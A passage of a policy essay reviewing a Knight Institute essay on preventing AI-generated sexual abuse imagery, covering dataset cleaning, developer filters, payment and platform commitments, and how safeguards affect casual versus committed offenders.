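The Knight Institute essay criticises AI policy for concentrating on models, and proposes starting from the harm and working back to everyone who could prevent it. Its example is image-based sexual abuse. It separates the intimate images in training data, the images a model produces, and the circulation of real and fake images, and asks who has the knowledge, resources and independence to deal with the first two.

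The essay argues that the people who compile training data are better placed than model developers to remove intimate images from it, because cleaning one dataset benefits every model trained on it. Organisations that work with victims know more about what counts as abuse and can supply lists of known images. Developers seem well placed to control a model's output because they can filter requests and results, but the essay calls for outsiders to help define the abuse and audit the filters.

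Other companies can make the abuse harder to sell or find. In 2024 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from several of them. Payment companies promised to help limit payments to businesses that produce or publish such images. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, promised to ban software designed to make them, and Microsoft agreed to test removing copies of reported images from its search results.

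The essay is better evidence of who could act than of what works, because it describes commitments rather than their results. Its examples also cover only those who handle the images or the money, which leaves out the pupil's friends. He made the picture for their approval, so if two of them had told him it was cruel, that might have stopped him sooner than a search engine could.

A company that runs its own image generator is probably best placed to intervene. It sees the request and can refuse before the picture exists, while the victim is still unharmed and the user has no reward. The essay compares such developers to car makers, who have to plan for "ordinary abuse" of their cars even if the law or a contract forbids it. Making a fake nude of a classmate is surely a foreseeable use of a tool that edits photos of people.

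The operator of a nudify site has no wish to refuse requests, so payment companies, hosting companies and the police are more likely to have an effect. For a model that people download, the developer's best opportunity to prevent misuse is before release. The essay cites research suggesting that changes to training data may be highly effective against some harms from such models, which is consistent with how little people used the filtered version of Stable Diffusion for sexual images.

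### Casual and committed offenders

The Scottish review reports an argument that situational prevention works best on casual offenders and worst on persistent ones. The evidence on deepfakes is consistent with this, since Grok's fee seems to have deterred many casual users, while Civitai's ban didn't deter its hobbyists.

A safeguard can stop most of a tool's users without preventing most of the fakes. Suppose 900 casual users make one fake each and 100 committed users make ten each, for a total of 1,900. A new obstacle that stops 80% of the casual users and 10% of the committed ones would stop 730 of the 1,000 users (73%) but prevent only 820 of the 1,900 fakes (43%). A company that counted only the users it stopped would overestimate the share of fakes it had prevented.

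Preventing 820 fakes would still be a good result for a measure as simple as a refusal or a small fee. It could also keep some curious users from discovering that they enjoy the attention. There is a better chance of stopping the committed users who remain by identifying them, as the police did with the recruiter called "Yuri". The threat of prison may not have deterred him, but being there makes it much harder for him to reach another victim.
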